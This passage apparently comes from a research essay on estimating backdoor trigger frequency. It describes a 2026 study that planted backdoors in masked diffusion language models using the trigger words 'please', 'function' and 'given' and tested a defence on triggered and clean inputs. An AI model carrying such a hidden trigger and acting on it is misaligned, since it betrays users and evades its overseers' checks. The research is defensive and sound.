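None of the three estimation studies ran this experiment, because none planted a trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does part of it, with language models that write by filling in blanks. The researchers retrained the same backdoor with the triggers "please", "function" and "given", which appear in 0.1, 15 and 23 per cent of clean coding instructions. They then tested how well their defence could tell 100 triggered inputs from 100 clean ones. They didn't test any method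 of estimating how often the triggers appear, and even "please" is common enough to measure by counting.
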